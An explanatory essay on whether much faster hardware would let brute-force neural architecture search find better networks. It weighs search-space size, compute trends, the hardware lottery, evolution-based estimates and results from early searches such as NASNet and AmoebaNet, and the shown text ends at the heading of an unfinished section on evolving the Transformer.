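# Could faster hardware find better neural networks by brute-force architecture search?

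## The claim and the background it needs

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and language models. A program proposes network designs, measures how well each one performs, and uses the results to propose more. In their 2019 survey, *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter date the first attempt they know of to 1989. The subject became mainstream after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search in 2017 whose designs performed competitively on standard tests of image recognition and language modelling.

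Searches of this kind consume a great deal of computing, which suggests a tempting argument. If computers became a thousand times faster, researchers could try a great many arrangements of neural networks by brute force and keep the ones that reason best. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Faster hardware lets researchers train and test more candidate architectures.
2. The larger pool contains architectures better than any that a smaller search would have turned up, and better by enough to matter.
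3. Tests pick those architectures out.
4. The winners still win when researchers build them at full size.

The conclusion needs all four. More trials follow from faster hardware almost by arithmetic, provided that researchers spend the extra speed on trials and not on something else. Whether the larger pool holds much better designs is a question about how good designs are spread among bad ones, and hardware has no influence on that. The last two steps concern measurement, and a faster chip does nothing for a test that measures the wrong thing. (Faster chips would also speed up the rest of AI research, which is a wider matter than whether architecture search works.)

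### Architectures, weights and training runs

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its architecture is the set of operations it contains and how they connect. An MIT News article on one search method describes the architecture of an image-recognition network as layers of computation with adjustable parameters. These parameters, called weights, usually start as random numbers and change throughout training, whereas designers settle the architecture before training begins. An architecture search normally varies only the architecture and leaves the training data, the examples the network learns from, unchanged.

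The simplest architectures are chains, in which each layer passes its output to the next. Elsken and colleagues describe a chain by the number of layers, the operation each layer performs, and the settings of that operation, such as the number of pattern detectors a layer applies to an image. Other architectures branch. A "skip connection" carries a layer's output past the next layer to a later one, which may add the incoming signals together or place them side by side. Human designers had already used skip connections successfully before the recent searches included them.

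A training run sets the weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step of this procedure, called gradient descent, is written w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Quanta Magazine (2022) compares the procedure to walking down a landscape in which height represents error. After many steps, researchers test the network on examples it did not train on, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

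All of this takes arithmetic, which is commonly measured in FLOP or GPU-days. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. A GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip on which most training runs. Zoph and Le's search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, according to Elsken and colleagues, which comes to between 16,800 and 22,400 GPU-days. A recent chip can perform many more FLOP in a day than a chip could in 2017, so comparing GPU-days across years can mislead.

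### What a search consists of

Elsken and colleagues divide any architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can propose, the search strategy decides which to try next, and performance estimation gives each candidate a score. The goal is to find the architecture A in the search space that minimises L_val(w*(A), A), where w*(A) is the weights that training produces for A, and L_val is the loss on examples held back from training. The term w*(A) is difficult to obtain because researchers have to carry out a training run for every candidate.

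Search spaces are large even after designers have cut them down. In a follow-up to the 2017 search, Zoph and other colleagues searched for two small building blocks, or cells, instead of whole networks, and stacked copies of them in a fixed pattern. Elsken and colleagues count 40 separate choices in that reduced space: each of the two cells has five blocks, each block has two inputs, and each input requires a choice of source and a choice of operation. If each choice offered only four options, there would be 4^40 designs, or about 10^24. Whether a search ran twenty thousand trials or twenty million, it would leave almost all of them untested. The case for a bigger search therefore depends on either good designs being common enough for a sample to include some, or the scores of early candidates giving usable hints about where better ones lie.

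Elsken and colleagues point out that restricting the search space with prior knowledge of what tends to work makes the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond what people already know. Brute force can discover a new kind of reasoning machine only if the search space includes one.

The simplest search strategy is random search, which picks candidates at random and keeps the best. An evolutionary strategy maintains a population of trained networks, copies one with a small mutation (such as an extra layer or a new skip connection), trains the copy and adds it to the population. Reinforcement learning, the method behind Zoph and Le's result, uses a second network to write descriptions of architectures and rewards it according to how well those architectures score. Strategies like the last two try to learn from earlier trials,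 but they get stuck among mediocre designs if they follow early successes too closely and waste trials on poor designs if they explore too widely.

Performance estimation uses most of the compute. The obvious method is to train every candidate in full and test it. Mengye Ren, a researcher who worked on an alternative, told Quanta Magazine that training takes "a pretty nontrivial amount of time" and that the approach scales badly to millions of possible designs. Researchers therefore use proxies, measurements that take less compute, such as testing a candidate after a short training run or testing a small version of it. They assume the ranking will hold for the full-size networks.

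The score also need not be related to reasoning. The MIT group tuned its networks to particular hardware, and MIT News reports that the networks ran 1.8 times faster on a mobile phone than standard models of similar accuracy. Song Han, one of the researchers, said the purpose was to take over the repetitive and tedious part of designing networks, and that such algorithms will never replace human engineers. This goal is much more modest than the one in the thousandfold argument.

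### Two ways to replace insight with compute

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay about how soon transformative AI might arrive. Kokotajlo says that compute can substitute for ideas in two ways. Researchers can use it to search for the ideas, or they can scale up what he calls the key variables, the size of the network and the length of its training, so that the problem gets easier and needs fewer ideas. He considers scaling "arguably more important" than search.

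Kokotajlo illustrates this with the invention of the aeroplane. The Wright brothers were first because of their insight and patient experiment, but he argues that engine technology determined the decade in which powered flight arrived. According to figures an assistant gathered for him, it arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He suggests that with engines a hundred times more powerful for the same weight, even a crude craft with a rotor at each tip would have flown without the Wrights' insights. He calls the precedent weak evidence about AI, which seems right for a single case.

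Kokotajlo claims that a design that works becomes easier to find as networks get larger and train for longer. In terms of search, scale raises the proportion of designs in the space that are good enough. He denies that any design works if it is big enough, and gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, which would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

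This matters for the thousandfold argument because both methods use the same compute. A laboratory with a thousand times more compute can train a thousand candidates with as much compute each as before, or one network with a thousand times as much, or something in between. If Kokotajlo is right about the order of importance, most of the benefit of faster hardware would come from larger training runs, and this could be true even if architecture search worked as its proponents hope.

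### The comparison with evolution

In the same essay, Kokotajlo constructs an argument against relying on search to show what a good objection would look like. The argument concerns data-efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. Humans are far more data-efficient than the AI systems he was considering.

According to the argument, transformative AI would have to do work such as managing companies or designing new chips, which doesn't supply as many examples as current systems need. Larger networks learn more from each example, but even if that trend continued for a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), they would still learn less from each example than people do. Closing the gap would take a new architecture or learning algorithm. Researchers had looked for one for decades without success, and the size of their models doesn't explain the failure, since there is no particular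 reason why efficient learning should require a network as big as a brain. The remaining option is automated search, but evolution found efficient learners only after many generations of large populations, so a few orders of magnitude more searching would probably be too little. A thousandfold speed-up is three orders of magnitude, and published estimates of the computation that evolution performed far exceed that of any training run to date.

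Kokotajlo writes that he doesn't buy the argument yet. He made up plausible premises without checking them, and some of them seemed false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight had to wait until machines matched birds' energy efficiency or their control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency, and control proved easier than it looked.

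Elsewhere in the essay he gives reasons to distrust evolution as a benchmark. A brain ten times larger would have used ten times the energy and made birth even harder, and a childhood ten times longer would have given predators more time to kill the child. Evolution therefore favored intricate, economical designs, even if a simple and wasteful one would have worked. On this view, the length of evolution's search is weak evidence of how long engineers would need to find a design that merely works, because engineers can accept the waste.

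That reply works well against the general comparison but less well against the example Kokotajlo chose. If short childhoods limited the time available for learning, then evolution was selecting for efficient learning, among other things, and how long evolution took is some evidence of how hard such learning is to find. Kokotajlo also expects engineers to search much more efficiently than evolution did, but he doesn't estimate how much more, and the disagreement depends largely on that number.

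### A general method still has to suit the problem

People who expect compute to win out over ingenuity often cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which observes that general methods that use computation have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Sutton but objects to a common reading of him. Byrnes argues that even if the best solution to a problem is a general method that uses computation, some such methods will fail however much compute they have. A plain network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next is a general method, but Byrnes says no amount of compute will make it match a Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most language models since. The method has to suit the problem and have the right learning algorithm and data.

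Byrnes gives an example of how much efficiency a mismatch can lose. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses its moves with the help of tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. Engineers programmed this procedure themselves instead of having the network learn it. A recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, could in principle learn to imitate tree search, but he guesses that the imitation might be a million times less efficient than the engineers' version. If so, hardware a thousand times faster would still leave a thousandfold handicap, whereas an architecture search able to propose tree search as a component could remove it.

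Byrnes attached "very low confidence" to the post, and in 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still held its views. He had also claimed that some kinds of information processing take an exorbitant amount of computation for deep neural networks as a whole. After criticism in the comments, he conceded that he should have limited this claim to any one specific architecture or learning framework. The narrower version leaves more room for architecture search, since a sufficiently broad search would move from one framework to another. His point about Sutton is a matter of logic, so it does not depend on whether his forecasts about Transformers are right.

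Applied to search, the objection is that the search space may not contain what is needed. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* supposes, for the sake of discussion, that the secret of human intelligence is a learning algorithm fundamentally different from that of deep neural networks, not just another architecture. The post offers no evidence for this and does not fully endorse it. If it were true, a program that rearranged layers and trained every candidate by gradient descent could run indefinitely without finding that algorithm. Researchers could let the program vary the learning algorithm too, but each added choice would multiply the number of candidates. Ten more choices with four options each would enlarge the space about a millionfold, compared with a thousandfold gain in the number of trials.

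## What a thousandfold speed-up would buy

If every trial in an architecture search costs the same, the compute budget is

C_total = N × C_trial

where N is the number of trials. For a language model, one training run takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, give the same proportionality for deep learning in general: the cost of training scales with the number of parameters times the number of data points.

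Suppose a laboratory can afford a thousand trials, each of which trains a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. One trial takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP and the whole search takes 1.2 × 10^21. With a thousand times more compute, the laboratory could choose any of these:

| Trials | Parameters per model | Training tokens per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 2 billion |
| about 32,000 | 560 million | 11 billion |
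| 1,000 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion |
| 1 | 100 billion | 2 trillion |

If the laboratory still runs a thousand trials, it can multiply both the parameters and the tokens in each by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The brute-force argument instead assumes a million trials at the original size. Kokotajlo's other option, scaling, is a single large run.

Thompson and colleagues found that, across image-recognition systems published in the years before 2020, the compute required grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, so a thousandfold increase in compute would improve performance by a factor of about 2.2. In the other fields they studied, the exponents ran from 7.7 to 50, which correspond to factors from 2.5 down to 1.15. The systems also differed in design, so these fits don't isolate the effect of size.

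### Counting designs

Suppose a network has 30 layers and the designer can choose among four operations for each layer. There are 4^30 possible designs, or about 10^18. If a laboratory could already try all of them, running a thousand times as many trials would let it try almost every design for a 35-layer network, because five more layers multiply the number of designs by 4^5, or 1,024. Another thousandfold increase would add about five more layers.

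Real searches offer more choices than this. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) allowed four heights, four widths and four numbers of pattern detectors in each layer, or 64 combinations. They trained 12,800 candidates, enough to try every two-layer network (4,096) but not every three-layer one (262,144). A thousand times as many trials, 12.8 million, would cover three layers but not the 16.8 million four-layer networks. These counts leave out skip connections. A 15-layer network has 105 places where the search could connect one layer to a later one, and choosing which to use multiplies the number of designs by 2^105, or about 4 × 10^31.

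Random search can find a good design without trying every design in the space. If one design in a million is good enough, a thousand random trials have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a million trials have a 63% chance, however large the space is. If only one design in 10^15 is good enough, both searches will almost certainly miss. A thousandfold increase in random trials therefore makes a big difference only when good designs are too rare for the old search to find but common enough for the new one.

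### Faster chips and more chips

Faster chips and more chips speed up a search in different ways. Training adjusts a network's weights in steps, and each step depends on the one before. A faster chip can shorten every step, so each run finishes sooner. More chips help when the work divides into independent pieces, as trials do. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs.

Zoph and Le's search still had to run partly in sequence, because the program that proposed candidates learned from the scores of earlier ones. Training 12,800 candidates 800 at a time takes about 16 rounds. With 12,800 GPUs, they could have trained everything in one round and finished in about a sixteenth of the time, but the program would have had to propose every candidate before it had any scores, which would have made the search random. Researchers who want to use more chips without losing this guidance have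 to keep the same number of rounds and train more candidates in each.

Splitting a single training run is harder. The usual method gives each chip a share of each batch of examples and then averages the results. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which way to shift the weights. Beyond a certain point, known as the critical batch size, more accuracy hardly reduces the number of steps. A common approximation is

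S ≈ S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

where S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and S_min is the number of steps that even an enormous batch would need. When B equals B_crit, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps. If the laboratory then uses ten times as many chips to process a batch ten times as large, the run takes 1.1 times the minimum. It finishes in 55% of the time, at best, and uses 5.5 times as much compute.

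The chips also have to exchange their results at every step, over links slower than the connections inside a chip. With enough chips, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. A thousand times more chips can therefore run a thousand times more small trials in a month, but they can't finish one trial a thousand times sooner. In this respect, brute-force search makes better use of many chips than a single training run does. But Thompson and colleagues point out that when researchers add chips or run them for longer, the cost rises at about the same rate as the compute.

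### How long a thousandfold gain takes

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and reports that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about 7.5 years. The growth came from both performance per chip and the number of chips, which each rose by a factor of 1.6 a year. After 7.5 years, the leading system would have about thirty times as many chips, each about thirty times as fast.

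The faster system would also need far more money and power. Pilz and colleagues found that hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 each year and power needs doubled. Over 7.5 years, those rates multiply the cost by about 125 and the power by nearly 190. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. On these trends, a system a thousand times faster would cost almost $900 billion and draw about 56 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate only to 2030, when the leading system would need 9 gigawatts, which they note is already more than any existing industrial facility uses.

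The rate of 2.5 times a year was fitted to systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Growth is slower if only the leaders are compared. Colossus had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit, which led in early 2019. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes about eleven years.

People who imagine computers a thousand times faster probably mean a thousand times more computing for the same money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 17 years, or between 14 and 22 years across Epoch's range of uncertainty. This projection is shaky because it rests on only three years of uneven data. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year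 as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fastest of all, because developers use more chips, use better ones and train for longer. The cost of that training has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
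| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 4.3 | Epoch AI |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 7.5 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance per chip in those supercomputers | 1.6× | 15 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 17 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips in general, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.38× | 21 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI chips in general, 32-bit arithmetic | 1.28× | 28 | Pilz and colleagues |

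The last two rows refer to how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but let the chip do more operations per second.

### The 2016 search at today's speeds

Part of the thousandfold speed-up has already happened. Zoph and Le's search used NVIDIA K40 GPUs, which ran for the full four weeks, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). That comes to 22,400 GPU-days, and *Searching Toward Pareto-Optimal Device-Aware Neural Architectures* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2018) lists the same total. (The 2017 paper gives the unit as GPU-hours, which must be a mistake.) A K40 could perform at most 4.29 trillion 32-bit operations per second, according to NVIDIA, so the search used at most about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

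NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at a peak of 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 930 times the K40's figure. At those peak rates, the search would take 24 GPU-days, or eight hours on one rack of 72 Rubin chips.

The search would also be cheap on rented older hardware, costing about $10,000. Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus imply that each of its chips, most of them NVIDIA H100s, performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, the search would take around 96 GPU-days. Nebius, which rents out computing, raised its H100 price to $4.50 an hour, effective 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Rents do not always fall as chips improve. H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026 and rents for the newer B200 had risen 120%, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported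 in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

These estimates use the chips' theoretical peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach. The networks in the 2016 search were also tiny by current standards, with a few million parameters, so each would leave much of a Rubin chip idle unless researchers ran several at once.

Epoch AI's comparison of two later chips shows a smaller gain. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times more performance. Zoph and colleagues used 500 P100s for four days in their follow-up search, which would take about 10 GPU-days on GB300s. The money that bought the chips for that search would now buy enough chips for about 37 such searches.

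Total computing capacity has grown much more than the speed of a single chip. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is over 400,000 times the combined peak of Zoph and Le's 800 chips. Colossus 2 could perform as many operations as their entire search in about six seconds, but the search itself would take longer because each trial is a long sequence of steps.

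### The hardware lottery

The 930-fold gain from the K40 to Rubin applies only to the arithmetic that Rubin does best. Most of the gain comes from using numbers with fewer bits and from tensor cores, circuits in modern AI chips that are built to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Epoch AI separates such innovations from the raw number of operations per second, which has grown only about 20% a year. An architecture made mostly of large matrix multiplications could run nearly a thousand times faster on Rubin than on a K40. An architecture that spends most of its time waiting for data will gain more like 67-fold, which is how much faster Rubin moves data to and from its memory. One that depends on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic will gain about 30-fold, in line with the increase in peak speed for that arithmetic.

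In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors handled matrix multiplication badly, so deep networks became practical only after researchers adapted graphics chips to the task in the 2000s. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

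The same thing can happen inside an architecture search. If every candidate gets an hour on a chip, a candidate with unusual operations will complete fewer training steps and score worse, even if it learns more from each step. Researchers can avoid this by giving every candidate the same number of steps, but then the unusual candidates take longer and cost more. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that researchers found hard to train on specialised chips because some of its operations differ from those of standard networks.

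Future chips may widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar architectures. Hooker reports that a new generation of chips typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that specialised hardware pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to build for architectures that already have customers. A thousandfold speed-up from such chips would help most with networks that resemble current ones, and less with the unfamiliar designs that a brute-force search is meant to find. Hooker acknowledges that the evidence is limited, since it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

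The hardware a network will run on also matters, as it did for the MIT group's phone networks. Cheng and colleagues describe searches that score candidates on memory and power use as well as accuracy and speed.

### Re-running evolution

The most extreme brute-force search would repeat evolution on a computer by simulating a population of animals and selecting for intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution. To finish in one year, a computer would need 10^31 FLOP per second with a very simple model of the neuron and 10^44 with a very detailed one, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total.

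Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied the computation in all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, about 10^25 FLOP per second, by the length of their evolution, about 10^16 seconds. The result, 10^41 FLOP, is her "evolution anchor". She put only about 10% weight on transformative AI requiring this much.

Colossus 2 could perform at most about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A machine a thousand times faster could perform 5 × 10^31, but Cotra's figure is still two billion times larger, and the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range is six million times larger. If the computing capacity of the largest data centre grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach Cotra's figure in about 31 years. If the data centre's power needs also kept doubling every year, it would by then use more power than the Earth receives from the Sun.

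The computation required could be much lower. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, whereas engineers could select directly for performance on tests of intelligence. They might also judge a simulated animal after an hour instead of a lifetime, which would reduce the computation by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra's figure would still be more than four orders of magnitude beyond the thousandfold computer, and better search methods would have to close that gap. Gradient descent is one candidate, since it calculates a useful change to every weight at once, while mutation makes changes at random.

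The estimates may also be too low, because they include the computation needed to simulate neurons but not the bodies, predators, rivals and landscapes that made intelligence useful. Engineers would have to simulate enough of these for selection to work, and they don't know which features of the environment mattered.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that evolution's success on Earth doesn't establish that a similar process would usually succeed, because any beings able to think about the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. They look for other evidence, such as complex abilities that evolved independently in separate groups of animals. If most planets with as much life as Earth never produce human-level intelligence, engineers might have to run a great many simulated evolutions before one worked.

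## Searches that trained candidates one by one

Engineers were evolving neural networks more than two decades before Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. In 1989, Geoffrey Miller, Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde published a method that encoded a network's connections as a string of symbols, trained each network, and bred new strings from those of the networks that learned best. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which starts with minimal networks and lets mutations add units and connections. NEAT evolves the weights too, so it doesn't need gradient descent. These methods, known as neuroevolution, let the search determine most of the design, but the networks were tiny.

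They were also hard to scale up. NEAT works in generations, and *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) points out that every network in one generation has to finish before the next can begin. On a large cluster, the machines with the fastest networks sit idle until the others finish. Zoph and Le considered neuroevolution flexible but too slow, or too dependent on rules of thumb, to be practical at large scale.

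### Zoph and Le's controller

Zoph and Le's alternative was a controller, a small recurrent network that learns to propose architectures. They tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The search repeated four steps:

1. The controller writes out an architecture one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the pattern detectors, and which earlier layers to connect to. Each pick is a random draw, with probabilities that depend on the picks so far.
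2. A GPU trains the resulting network from scratch, with 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed, which widens the gap between good networks and very good ones.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights so that the choices behind high rewards become more likely.

In simplified form, the adjustment is

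θ ← θ + η × (1/m) Σ_k Σ_t ∇_θ log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}; θ) × (R_k − b)

where θ is the controller's weights, η is the step size, m is the number of networks in the batch, a_t is the t-th choice in the description of network k, R_k is that network's reward, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. If a network beats the recent average, the controller becomes more likely to repeat its choices. If it falls short, they become less likely. Accuracy is the only feedback, so the controller can't calculate which choice was responsible and has to work it out from many trials.

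Zoph and Le fixed much of the design before the search began. Every layer was a convolution, which slides pattern detectors across the image, and each setting had only a few permitted values. They started with six-layer networks and allowed two more layers after every 1,600 candidates.

After 12,800 candidates, the best network misclassified 5.50% of the test images. Removing all its skip connections raised the error to 7.97%. Zoph and Le then let the controller also choose how far each detector moves between readings. This larger space contained all the earlier designs, but the search found a worse network, with 6.01% error. They then restricted the search instead, inserting two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at fixed positions and having the controller design blocks of three layers at a time. The resulting network had 4.47% error. Adding 40 pattern detectors to every layer by hand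 lowered the error to 3.65%.

The best hand-made network at the time, a version of DenseNet, had 3.46% error. Zoph and Le's network had a higher error than that but beat another DenseNet, which had 3.74%. They considered this the fairer comparison because the 3.46% version used a parameter-saving technique that theirs lacked. The search, with human help at the end, had therefore roughly matched human designers.

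Zoph and Le had a clearer success with language. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the controller designed the cell of a recurrent network, the unit that updates the network's memory after each word. About 6 × 10^16 cells were possible, and they allowed 15,000 trials. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 60 equally likely words. The best network with the new cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model, but it had more than twice as many weights. A network with the new cell and nearly the same size as the earlier model reached 64.0.

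The cell also worked on tasks outside the search. It raised the BLEU score by 0.5 in a Google translation system that engineers had tuned for the LSTM, the standard recurrent cell since 1997. BLEU rates translations out of 100 by how closely they match human ones. But the first few steps of the new cell closely resembled an LSTM, and Zoph and Le had modelled the search space on the LSTM's construction, including its memory variables.

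### How long the 2016 search took

Zoph and Le's paper doesn't state how long the search ran, and later accounts differ by a factor of two. Zoph and colleagues later reported that it used 800 GPUs for 28 days, which is the source of the 22,400 GPU-days in later tables. But the researchers told MIT Technology Review (*How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law*, 2017) that the project had used hundreds of chips for two weeks. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (White and colleagues, 2023) also gives two weeks, on 800 GPUs, or 11,200 GPU-days.

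The higher figure has the better source, because Zoph and Le co-wrote the paper it comes from. Both accounts could also be correct, since they ran more than one search on CIFAR-10. A single search may have taken two weeks and the whole project four. This is unconfirmed, so it seems safest to treat 22,400 GPU-days as the total for the project and an upper limit for one search.

Renting 800 GPUs from Amazon cost about $120,000 a week at the time, according to MIT Technology Review, so four weeks would have cost about $480,000. That is nearly fifty times the roughly $10,000 that the same computation would cost on rented H100s in October 2026. Even Google's researchers considered the method too expensive to use outside research.

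### Searching for a cell

In their 2017 follow-up, Zoph and colleagues searched for cells instead of whole networks because they had noticed that successful hand-made image networks repeat the same few patterns. The finished networks, called NASNets, use two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, while a reduction cell halves them. All the normal cells in a network share one design, and so do all the reduction cells, but each copy learns its own weights.

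The controller made 40 choices of inputs and operations for the two cells, and also chose how to combine the results in each of their ten blocks. The total was 50 choices, however many copies of the cells the finished network contained. People fixed the overall layout, the number of cells and the number of pattern detectors. They also picked the 13 permitted operations, choosing ones that were common in published networks.

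This allowed Zoph and colleagues to search with small networks and then build large ones. They trained 20,000 candidates on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes each, then trained the best 250 until they stopped improving. The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days. (The paper's appendix gives 450 GPUs, which explains why *ASAP* (2019), a paper on a method that needs less computation, lists 1,800 GPU-days.) The search tried more candidates than the 2016 search but used less than a tenth of the GPU-days, partly because the chips were newer.

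They then stacked more copies of the best cells and trained the resulting network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 82.7% of test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-made network. It was only as accurate as SENet, a hand-made network that was still unpublished, but needed 44% less arithmetic per image. The saving in arithmetic may be more impressive than the accuracy, since the search had scored candidates only on accuracy.

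NASNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 was less secure, because it depended on cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of each image. With cutout, the largest NASNet had 2.40% error and the best hand-made network, Shake-Shake, had 2.56%. Without it, Shake-Shake was ahead, with 2.86% to NASNet's 2.97%. Cutout made a bigger difference than the choice between the two architectures. Zoph and colleagues also invented a training technique for NASNets that randomly switches off more and more connections as training proceeds, and reported that it improved the results significantly. Differences in error between finished networks can therefore come from training as well as architecture.

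### Ageing evolution

Researchers returned to evolutionary search around the same time. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), Esteban Real and colleagues started with very simple networks and built them up through mutations, which left much more of the design open than the NASNet search did. Evolved image networks still performed worse than hand-made ones. In their 2018 paper, Real and colleagues instead used the NASNet search space, which has a fixed layout and a list of eight operations.

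Their program first trains 100 random designs. It then picks 25 networks at random from this population and copies the design of the most accurate one with a small mutation. The mutation either changes where one operation gets its input or replaces the operation with another. In about 5% of cases, the copy is exact. The program trains the new network from scratch, adds it to the population and removes the oldest network, regardless of its accuracy. Many machines run this cycle at once without waiting for each other.

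The new idea was to remove the oldest network. Evolutionary searches, including the 2017 one, had commonly removed the worst of the sample. But training involves chance, so a mediocre design sometimes gets a lucky score, and a program that keeps that network indefinitely goes on copying it. When no network stays forever, a design survives only if its descendants also score well after retraining. Real and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores. Removing the oldest did at least as well as removing the worst, and significantly better as the problem grew larger.

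"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" reported the first controlled comparison of evolution, reinforcement learning and random search for image networks. Each method ran five times, with the same search space, the same training code and 20,000 candidates per run. One run took about seven days on 450 K40 GPUs, or 3,150 GPU-days, so the 15 runs would have used about 47,000 GPU-days.

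Evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning, but both had reached similar accuracy by the end. Evolution's networks needed less arithmetic per image. Random search finished behind both, although Real and colleagues acknowledge that it might produce equally good networks if run for a very long time. Later studies tested random search much more thoroughly. Real and colleagues also noticed that evolution and reinforcement learning seemed to be approaching the same limit on accuracy. If the search space set that limit, running either method for longer would have gained little, and progress would have required a different space or larger networks.

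The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, classified 82.8% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The largest NASNet, which was about the same size, scored 82.7%, and the best hand-made network in Real and colleagues' comparison trailed AmoebaNet-A by 1.3 points. Real and colleagues then enlarged AmoebaNet-A from 87 million weights to 469 million, which raised its accuracy by 1.1 points to 83.9% but required 4.5 times as much arithmetic per image. Enlarging the network therefore added nearly as much accuracy as the better architecture had. They did not enlarge the hand-made networks in the same way, so some of the final 2.4-point lead may come from size alone.

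Real and colleagues also improved on an evolved design by hand. They looked at which mutations were still helping late in one search and applied more of them. The result, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition to train a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet at the lowest cost. Training it cost $49.30, 16% less than the runner-up, a hand-designed ResNet trained on the same hardware.

### Evolving the Transformer

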